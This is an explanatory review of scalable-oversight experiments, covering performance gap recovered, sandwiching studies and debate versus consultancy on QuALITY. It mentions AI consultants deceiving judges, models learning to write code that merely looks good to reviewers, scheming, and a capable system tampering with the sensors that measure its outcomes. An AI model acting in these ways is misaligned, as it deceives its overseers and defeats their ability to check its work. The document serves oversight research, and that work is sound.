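# Shared Metrics in Scalable Oversight Experiments: Performance Gap Recovered, Sandwiching and Debate on Reading Comprehension

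## The measures and the question they raise

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably even when they know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes supervision as the labels, reward signals or critiques that shape a system's behaviour. A widely used form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF works well as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

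Human reviewers may not be able to judge code written by a model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, a human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer's verdict would then depend on how good the code looks, and a model trained on such verdicts would learn to write code that looks good. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses much the same example and presents it as something that could happen soon, because models already write so much code.

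Researchers have proposed several ways to help the reviewer, most of which use AI. For example, a second model might criticise the code or help break the review into pieces small enough for a person to check.

### Why oversight is hard to test

Testing whether any of these proposals works is difficult because scoring a method requires someone who can judge its answers. If a reviewer approves the program with an AI critic's help, someone has to check whether the approval was right, and anyone who could do that could have reviewed the program in the first place. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes wanting to do better on tasks "where we don't even know what it means to do a better job".

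Some tasks cannot be given an answer key, however much money or time is spent. One example from AI safety research, given in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), is deciding how much an experiment on one model matters to whether a different AI agent is scheming, that is, behaving well in training in order to gain power later. Human experts are likely to disagree about such judgements, but most current oversight methods rely on a single person being able to get each small judgement right.

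In 2022, Bowman and colleagues noted that no system yet exceeded human abilities across the board, so people could often check a system's work without elaborate oversight methods. Researchers who wanted to study the oversight of more capable systems therefore had to create the gap in ability between overseer and system themselves.

The common solution does this with a task whose answers are already known. The experimenter withholds the answers and handicaps the overseer, meaning the person or model that supervises. To do so, the experimenter can recruit people who lack the relevant expertise, give them less time, hide a document from them, or use a small model instead of a person. The overseer then uses the oversight method as if nobody knew the answers, and the experimenter scores the results against the known answers.

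The experimenter needs reference labels, a floor and a ceiling. The reference labels are the correct answers, which the experimenter holds and the overseer is not meant to use. The floor is the score without the oversight method, such as the overseer's accuracy alone. The ceiling is the score the experimenter takes as the best achievable, such as the accuracy of experts. A helpful method should raise the score above the floor, and a very good one should bring it close to the ceiling.

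Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the reference labels would not exist in the situation they ultimately care about, where models solve tasks that humans cannot evaluate. The experiment only simulates that situation, so its value depends on how closely the artificial gap between supervisor and model resembles the real one.

### Performance gap recovered

The most explicit of the measures is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced at OpenAI. In their experiments a small, weak model plays the part of the human overseer and a larger model plays the part of the system that outstrips it. Calculating the score takes three steps:

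1. The experimenter trains the weak model on reference labels and measures its accuracy, which is the floor. The weak model then labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. The strong model trains on those imperfect labels. Its accuracy afterwards is the result.
3. A separate copy of the strong model trains on reference labels instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

PGR is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that the result covers:

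PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time, and a strong model is right 70% of the time after learning from the weak model's labels and 80% after learning from correct ones. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is negative if the strong model does worse than its supervisor.

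Burns and colleagues use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model. They found it in nearly all their settings, though its size varied greatly from task to task. A strong model could simply learn to copy the weak model, mistakes included. But Burns and colleagues reasoned that the strong model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from large amounts of text, so the weak labels may only need to indicate which task to apply that knowledge to.

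The same arithmetic works for any experiment with a floor and a ceiling, whether or not it involves training. "Gap fraction" is a convenient name for the general form. For example, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applies the PGR formula to debate. The floor is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the possible answers, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who can also read the text.

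### Sandwiching, debate and the stories

Sandwiching is an experimental design with no formula of its own. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as the experts would want, without their help.

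One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much outdated research and many uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Clinicians would examine the results only once these people were confident they had succeeded. Bowman and colleagues describe the aim as repeating such trials until researchers have techniques that work on the first attempt, without expert correction. Their own study used a simplified version, in which human participants questioned an AI assistant and the answer key of an existing dataset replaced the experts.

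Debate is an oversight method that researchers often test using sandwiching, an experimental setup. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems argue for opposing answers, each trying to win, and a less informed judge decides between them. Each system has a strong incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge does not have to find them unaided. For this to favour the truth, lying has to be harder than refuting a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer after the debate.

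A debate score is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the usual one is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge with no opponent. The experimenter assigns the adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge does not know which. A judge who believed every adviser would therefore score 50%, the same as by guessing between the two answers. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the person giving feedback faces a persuasive expert who may be arguing for something false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

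Many of these experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether language models could understand a long document, when most of the best models could process only a few hundred words. The passages, many of them science fiction stories, average about 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and each question has four possible answers. To find the hard questions, the researchers gave some readers only 45 seconds with the text. The HARD subset consists of the questions that most of these readers got wrong, about half of the 6,737 in the dataset. New readers with unlimited time, answering by majority vote, got 93.5% right on a sample of the whole dataset and 89.1% on its HARD questions.

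QuALITY suits oversight experiments because an experimenter can turn a capable reader into a weak overseer by restricting access to the story. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes with the story. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, used a hidden-text setup, in which the debaters can read the story and the judge cannot. The judge sees only the arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the original. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge helps little, and the judge has to rely on what the debaters choose to reveal.

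### Agreement, convenience or coordination

Researchers were still using all of these measures in 2026. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a sandwiching experiment that uses expert evaluation as an approximate upper limit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes an alternative to debate and treats debate as the natural baseline, on the grounds that it has been the predominant method in the field. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) again compares debate with consultancy. Anthropic made PGR the target for a team of AI systems doing research on their own.

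This much reuse might mean that researchers agree on what successful oversight is, or only that these measures are easy to use. Counting papers cannot show which explanation is right, because the count could be the same either way. The evidence has to come from how researchers define the measures and what they do when the scores are bad.

If researchers agree on what "success" means, they should set floors and ceilings the same way from one study to the next. Those choices largely define success, because they fix the score a method has to beat and the best score it could have reached. In the PGR example above, raising the ceiling from 80% to 90% cuts the score from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the strong model's answers don't change. Researchers who agree should also be able to name a score that would count as success, preferably before they run the experiment. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024)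 suggest such a standard in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They write that strong evidence for debate would be a judge who does significantly better than the same judge answering alone, and perhaps even as well as a judge who has the source text.

If researchers agree that a score measures success, their agreement should show most clearly when scores are poor, because a poor score should lower their opinion of the method. One bad result may not prove much, since the models may have been too weak or their instructions badly written. But if researchers explain away every bad result, they probably don't regard the score as a measure of success.

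If researchers used these measures for convenience, they would choose tasks because the labels already existed, and would seldom pay for new labels on tasks closer to the real problem. Definitions would shift between papers, with each team adopting whatever floor and ceiling were easiest to compute from its dataset. Nobody would state a threshold for success, because nobody had chosen the measure with one in mind. The use of existing labels is the weakest of these signs, since every experiment of this kind needs an answer key and even researchers in complete agreement might well start with the same datasets. It would be stronger evidence of convenience if they knew of a better task and rejected it because it cost too much.

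A third possibility is that researchers coordinate on a measure but disagree about what it shows. A team that uses QuALITY because the previous team did can compare its results with the earlier ones, which is a sensible reason to use it even for someone who doubts that reading a story is much like reviewing a million lines of code. Definitions would then stay fairly stable, as they would if researchers agreed, but people would draw opposite conclusions from the same number. Suppose judges do ten points better with debate than with consultancy. One researcher might see a reason to start training models with debate, while another might reply that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

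Stable definitions are therefore not enough to establish agreement. A shared threshold or a shared reaction to failure would be much better evidence. Different measures may also have different explanations, since a formula such as PGR is easier to keep the same than an experiment that depends on who the judges are and how long they may read.

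## Sandwiching experiments with human overseers

### The rule that keeps experts out

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a procedure in which researchers train a model twice. The first time, experts provide the demonstrations and feedback, and the resulting model is the standard for comparison. The second time, people who are worse at the task than the model try to train it to the same standard. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers teach a model to solve small programming puzzles, and people who cannot code then try to match the result. In another, bilingual speakers train a model to translate between English and French, and people who know only one of the languages try to do as well, perhaps with a dictionary.

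The less capable group may use plenty of help. Cotra suggested models that explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, and splitting a problem among many people. But the experts must not contribute to this help, and the second round of training must not use anything they have written or labelled. Otherwise the experiment would only show that a model can learn from experts, which was not in doubt.

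John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, spelled out this condition in a comment on the post and predicted that many readers would miss it, although it was what made the problem interesting. Cotra agreed and said the post should have emphasized it more.

Wentworth and Cotra disagreed about how hard the problem was. Wentworth gave an 80% chance that a solution that works across subjects would require major conceptual progress. Wentworth argued by analogy with a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but little law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expected an owner with legal expertise to get a much better contract than the pair would, even though people have been hiring lawyers for centuries. Cotra thought researchers had put too little effort into the problem to know whether it was easy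 or very hard.

Another commenter doubted that sandwiching could work for moral questions. Crowd workers and professional ethicists might disagree about abortion without either group being mistaken, and it is not obvious why the ethicists' answer should be the target. Sandwiching requires a subject on which people accept the experts' judgment, as most people do in medicine.

### The inner and outer loops

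Bowman and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts apply an oversight method to the model until they believe the model does the task well. They may question it, retrain it or have other models criticise it. In the outer loop, experts examine the result, and the researchers use their verdict to improve the method for the next round.

Each verdict gives the researchers some expert information, which they can use to shape the method in the next round. After enough rounds, the method could satisfy these experts on this task but be useless elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on a draft of Cotra's post, saw value in having people who are harder to fool check the work of people who are easier to fool, "so long as we don't try too many times".

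The method has to work on the first attempt. If a model knew more than any expert, nobody could tell its overseers that the first attempt had failed, so they would not get a second one.

### What Bowman and colleagues measured

Their own experiment was a small proof of concept. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY with a limit of five minutes per question, too little time to read a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained with RLHF to be helpful in conversation.

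Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a different 100 alone. They could ask the assistant anything. They could also reset the conversation, which erased it from the model's memory, to see whether the assistant would give the same answer again. On QuALITY, the assistant had the full story, and participants could scroll through the text themselves within the time limit.

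The results exclude one participant from each task because both outperformed the model, and sandwiching requires overseers who do worse than the model. Working alone, the excluded MMLU participant scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%, and the excluded QuALITY participant scored 89%, while the rest averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but they thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

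| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, by vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model shown five solved examples | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model choosing the best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

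For the best-of-20 result, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the reasoning to use. Votes from more confident people carried more weight.

A person using the assistant beat the model's best result alone by about ten points on both tasks, and every participant included in the results scored above 71% with help. Voting brought the assisted group to within eight points of the expert figure on QuALITY and twelve on MMLU. Pang and colleagues measured the expert figure for QuALITY by giving readers unlimited time, whereas the 90% for MMLU is the dataset creators' estimate of how a committee of experts would do.

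The two excluded participants, working alone, also scored higher than the assisted groups did by voting, though on different questions. The assistant could therefore have looked much less useful with different overseers. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged this selection effect and considered it unavoidable, since sandwiching requires overseers who lack something the model can supply.

Participants also stated how confident they were in each answer. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy, so a person who is 80% sure and right 80% of the time has an error of zero. The assistant raised average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Calibration error fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY, because people had been underconfident when working alone, but rose from 6 points to 12 on MMLU.

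Confident mistakes are the more serious problem for oversight, since an unsure overseer can withhold approval. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the assisted group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%. Only 81% of those answers were right, so the group was almost certain of about 16 wrong answers. On QuALITY, the vote reached that confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them. Bowman and colleagues concluded that chatting with a model was not good enough for high-stakes decisions. They had called it a trivial baseline from the start, and their main claim was that researchers could now run experiments of this kind.

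### What the simplifications saved and cost

Bowman and colleagues kept the model fixed, so their non-experts produced a list of answers instead of the better-trained model in Cotra's proposal. This saved the expense of training and let the team concentrate on how people question an assistant. But the experiment could not show whether those answers would make good training data, and a model trained on them might learn the group's confident mistakes. The assistant also had no opportunity to learn which false claims its overseers tend to accept.

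Bowman and colleagues also used the datasets' answer keys instead of experts. An answer key is free and gives immediate answers, but it limits the experiment to questions with one undisputed answer. Cotra had asked for "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, where no simple rule can score the result. For example, a doctor reading a model's advice might notice that it left out a dangerous drug interaction, but a multiple-choice key can't be used to record that omission. Bowman and colleagues added that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model already had some training for the task. They expected oversight to matter most on work unlike anything in a model's training.

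The most serious departure was revealing the correct answer after each question. Participants could then see which ways of questioning the assistant worked, and Bowman and colleagues hoped this would encourage them to try more approaches. But the answer key stood in for the experts, so participants were getting expert feedback after every question, in a loop that was supposed to exclude experts. The feedback does not seem to have raised scores much. Participants improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their assisted work, and three of the eight did not improve at all.

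The inner loop ends when the overseers judge that their method is reliable enough to use. This is the hardest decision in the procedure, and participants never had to make it because they saw the right answer every few minutes. The experiment therefore could not test whether the procedure produces a method that people can trust on the first attempt. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged this and said they expected to let participants in later work practise on a different task instead.

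Wentworth's prediction doesn't fit this study, whose authors understood the rule and chose to relax it, but it better fits some later uses of the term "sandwiching". *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists weak-to-strong generalization, which replaces the human overseers with a small model, among the methods that researchers have assessed with sandwiching. By contrast, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* keeps to the original rule. A non-expert user directs the model without the expert's involvement, and the expert then judges how closely the output matches what the user wanted.

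### Whether the participants were overseeing the model

Follow-up was slow at first. A reader who reviewed Cotra's post 20 months after it appeared found that researchers had done little sandwiching work, while many people were fine-tuning models with RLHF for various purposes. The reader suspected that deliberately handicapping a model to understand it better had less appeal.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the 2022 result most closely in *Confirmation Bias*, using transcripts of the original conversations and of an unpublished replication with a stronger model. On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, whereas the reverse might be expected if participants did well because they cross-examined the assistant, as Bowman and colleagues had suggested. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong,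 and they did best when they sent none. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the pattern was stronger in the replication, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8.

They suggest a simpler explanation: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers on the rest. A person who can answer some history questions and a model that can answer some chemistry questions can together do better than either alone, even if the person never catches an error by the model. The message counts do not prove this explanation, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions. If it is right, the advantage should shrink as models improve and disappear once the model can answer every question the person can.

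QuALITY showed no such pattern, and the explanation would not work there because participants would not already know the plot of an obscure science fiction story. They asked the assistant for quotations and searched the text for them, or looked up a name it had mentioned to check its account of the scene. This checking is much closer to oversight. Participants needed access to the story to do it, so the experiment is good evidence about overseers who can check individual claims but lack the time to check everything.

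Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that most people could not answer from general knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers selected questions so that the AI answered exactly 75% of them correctly, which is the score a participant would get by always agreeing with the AI.

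In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They scored 55% before talking to the assistant, a version of GPT-3.5 that scored 75% alone. Those who only talked to the assistant then scored 69%, significantly worse than the assistant alone. Those who first read arguments the assistant had written for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the assistant's score. The two-sided arguments did seem to help when the assistant was wrong.

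The longer version examines the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the assistant had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the assistant gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer from its replies. People can catch some of a model's errors by questioning it, but Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that lies consistently.

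The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the other group 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

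Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The suggested questions were also of limited use. Experts reviewed those for the twelve problems GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

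Ten more people did the same research without AI. They also averaged 73%, and two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers did harm, but the result suggests that a good researcher could have found many of the errors. Recchia and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o this skill by training it on the two best participants' research records, but it did no better than when they asked it the questions directly. They were attempting the training step that Bowman and colleagues had left out, although their data came from people who had not been overseeing a model.

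How bad these results look depends on which score is used as the floor. In the preliminary experiment, people scored about 16 points higher than they did unaided, which would count as a success if the floor were the person alone. But they scored slightly lower than the model alone, so they would have done better by agreeing with everything it said. The second comparison is more relevant to oversight, because an overseer who adds nothing to the model's own answer is not supervising it. Bowman and colleagues reported both comparisons, and their assisted participants scored higher in each.

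Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-option questions, and they caution that the failures are weak evidence about more elaborate methods, such as debate with several rounds. Still, they knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method had outperformed people who simply read a frontier model's honest answer.

Related work on combining human and AI judgement has a somewhat different aim and has had more success. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paid raters judged whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate, and some of them saw information from an AI fact-checking assistant above each sentence. According to a later paper, *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the combination could beat either people or the AI alone when the researchers divided the cases between the raters and the AI and gave the raters targeted help.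 Just showing raters the model's output often achieved nothing. The later paper covers more kinds of task and identifies the main difficulties as knowing which cases to send to a person and helping that person spot the AI's mistakes.

### When models pass the experts

A sandwiching experiment needs experts who are better than the model, and they are becoming hard to find for Cotra's example of health advice. In 2021, GPT-3 could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on the internet but worse advice than a doctor. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A panel of 21 American and British generalists correctly diagnosed 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses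 by far*, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

Doctors who could look things up would probably have done better, and a team of specialists might do better still. But if this panel's performance were the ceiling, an oversight method that reached it would give patients far worse diagnoses than the unsupervised system does.

Researchers can still have an answer key when models outperform experts. The published record of a difficult medical case, for example, includes the diagnosis that the doctors eventually reached, often after tests that were not available at the start, and researchers can score an overseer's decisions against it. Cotra anticipated this option in an appendix, using the example of a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could judge its picks a year later by how the shares had performed. Cotra was wary of relying on outcomes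 alone, because a sufficiently capable system might interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them. Outcomes are also less useful for judging advice than for judging diagnoses, since a patient may recover despite bad advice.

Cotra also suggested giving the same AI assistance to experts and to ordinary people. If the results of training depend mostly on the assistance, models trained by the two groups should behave alike, even when the models have more knowledge than either group. Agreement would be encouraging, but it could also mean that the assistance misled both groups in the same way.

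*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to score models on tasks that are beyond any single expert. Each expert judges only that a particular answer is wrong, based on their own specialty. A cardiologist may rule out a heart condition, for example, without knowing what the patient does have. The paper shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from many such judgements, either alone or combined with a few complete answers. The experts still have to be right about their own part of the problem.

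Cotra mainly hoped that researchers could do most of the work while experts were still ahead of the models. If a method worked in several subjects, for overseers of different abilities, Cotra saw no particular reason why it should stop working once models went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. The strategy that Recchia and colleagues think they found in the MMLU transcripts is a counterexample, because it works only while the person knows things that the model does not. They also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and better than either alone when the people were better than the AI.

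A sandwiching experiment would therefore be more convincing if the researchers repeated it with stronger models and the same overseers, to see whether the overseers still contribute. Practical experience cannot yet provide this evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

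## Debate experiments on stories the judge cannot read

Participants in the 2022 sandwiching study could search the QuALITY story when they doubted the assistant. Most debate experiments on these stories hide the text from the judge, who must decide using only the debaters' arguments and quotations.

Access to the story stands in for expertise. The judge may read as well as the debaters, but only the debaters know what happens in the story. Using fiction seems to have kept judges from guessing the answers. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

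According to Kenton and colleagues, two earlier studies, both from 2022, had people debate questions from the same dataset, QuALITY, for one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide how long each debate lasted and recruited most of their participants from New York University's debate team.

### One question from start to verdict

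On each turn, a debater can write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. The software highlights verified quotations in yellow, so the judge knows that those exact words appear in the story. It also lists them beside the debate in the order they occur. Debaters can describe other parts of the story in their own words, but the judge cannot check these descriptions. A full round reveals at most 1.8% of an average story.

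After each round, the judge gives a probability for each answer and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty to continue. The judge's score is:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops immediately scores −1, and the best possible score is 0. Judges therefore do best to report honest probabilities and stop when another round is unlikely to help.

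One of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues chose to publish concerns "The Cool War", a spy story in which a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans in Stockholm. The question is why he sells them the arms. Debater A has the correct answer, that Pashkov wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, while Debater B has to argue that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

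The judge starts at 50% for each answer. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Debater A quotes a report of the Cubans' arrest, in which they complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. Debater B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." Both quotations are genuine, and B's seems to answer the question directly. The judge moves to 70% for B, asks A to show that the fat little Russian is Pashkov, and asks B for the whole passage around the sale.

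A replies with a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge now leans 60% towards A but still does not see how the framing worked. In the third round, A quotes a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice he got from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, and then a later report that it was found. B supplies part of the passage the judge has asked for twice, in which Pashkov slips the same invoice into his pocket. The judge votes for A with 99% confidence, noting that A's evidence comes later in the story and that B has not disputed it.

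Another judge faced the same question in a consultancy, where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer. Over eleven speeches, the consultant kept returning to the line about disturbances near the United States. When the judge asked what an opponent would say, the consultant brought up the Cubans' arrest but called that case a tough sell, and never mentioned the stolen car. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence but voted for the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

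### What the main studies found

Michael and colleagues tested human debaters and GPT-4. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Ansh Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a debater and a judge together. Khan and colleagues then tried more persuasive models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate copies of itself.

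The table gives judge accuracy in each study. A blind judge sees only the question and the two answers. A dash means the study's main comparison did not use that score.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Floor | Consultancy | Debate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% |
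| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, trained | Claude 2, trained | 67% (blind judge) | – | 78% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% (blind judge) | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% (blind judge) | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | 50% (guessing) | 68% | 77% | – |

In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, which accounts for most of the errors in consultancy. GPT-4 was much less effective at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. It also repeated the same quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent, which may be why debate had no advantage with AI debaters.

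Michael and colleagues estimated their ceiling by asking the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters thought about one in eight answers was arguable or wrong, so even a perfect reader would score below 100%.

The judges' performance looks worse when measured by score than by accuracy. Scores averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three, the average judge would have scored better by declaring 50% at the start and stopping.

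Radhakrishnan's debater wrote a single argument for each answer and never saw the opposing one. It marked its quotations, and a program checked them against the story. Even a harmless copying error made a quotation "unverified", and the judge was instructed to trust only verified ones. The debater was trained to convince the judge, while the judge was trained on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, about 11 points above the blind judge's 67%. The blind judge may have scored that high because the wording of the questions and answers contained clues to the correct answer.

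Khan and colleagues got a positive result with AI debaters, which Michael and colleagues had not. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. Judges read three rounds of these arguments, up to 900 words in total. Using the PGR formula, Khan and colleagues calculated that debate closed about 60% of the gap between a blind GPT-4-Turbo judge and one with the story. Human judges did better, at 88%. The human ceiling of 89% comes from the readers in the original QuALITY study. The true ceiling is probably higher, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that those readers had all answered correctly.

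They also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent. An experimenter can reward a model for winning debates without knowing the right answers, so if debaters with the correct answer tend to win, this training might make models more truthful.

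The consultancy score of 54% calls for some caution because, as Arnesen and colleagues point out, the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, and a judge that always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. They trained their own judge on human verdicts to make it less credulous. With this judge, training the debater to win raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade had no clear effect.

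Their most informative comparison is with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one-sided cases for both answers, written by advisers who never see each other's arguments. Judges were 75% accurate with double consultancy, 68% with ordinary consultancy and 77% with debate. Showing the judge both cases therefore accounts for about seven of the nine points that debate gained over ordinary consultancy. Letting debaters answer each other, which is supposed to be what makes debate work, added two points at most. Judges were also as accurate after one turn of debate as after two.

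### When the judge can see everything

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, liked the paper by Khan and colleagues but thought the abstract overstated its result. According to the abstract, debate consistently helps models and people answer questions. Greenblatt wanted it to specify that this result was on QuALITY, with debaters who were similar to the judges except that they knew more. The setup assumes that the AI and the judge are equally clever and differ only in what they know. Greenblatt wrote that this might describe the future but is far from certain. A more natural test would use something like physics questions with a weaker model as the judge, and compare debate with asking the judge without a debate.

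One author agreed that the abstract needed a caveat, and it now names the QuALITY task. The author said the team had first tried other datasets without hidden text, using GPT-4 as both debater and judge, and had failed to improve on the judge's own answers. The author did not regard a few weeks of failed attempts as strong evidence, but would think less of debate if debaters from the next generation of models could not help a GPT-4 judge on tasks where the newer models did much better alone.

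Kenton and colleagues ran a broader test in 2024, with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Three tasks had a text that only the debaters could read. On these, debate again beat blind answering, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it could read the text, without any debate.

The other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, had no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on these too, but it did much less well against the judge answering alone. On the tasks without images, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little as a judge and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It made both the weakest and the strongest judges worse. The strongest was as capable as the debaters, so there was no gap to close. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference.

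Kenton and colleagues did find an advantage for debate over consultancy in cases where the adviser argues for the answer it would choose itself, which is closer to how people use AI. In consultancy, judges believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

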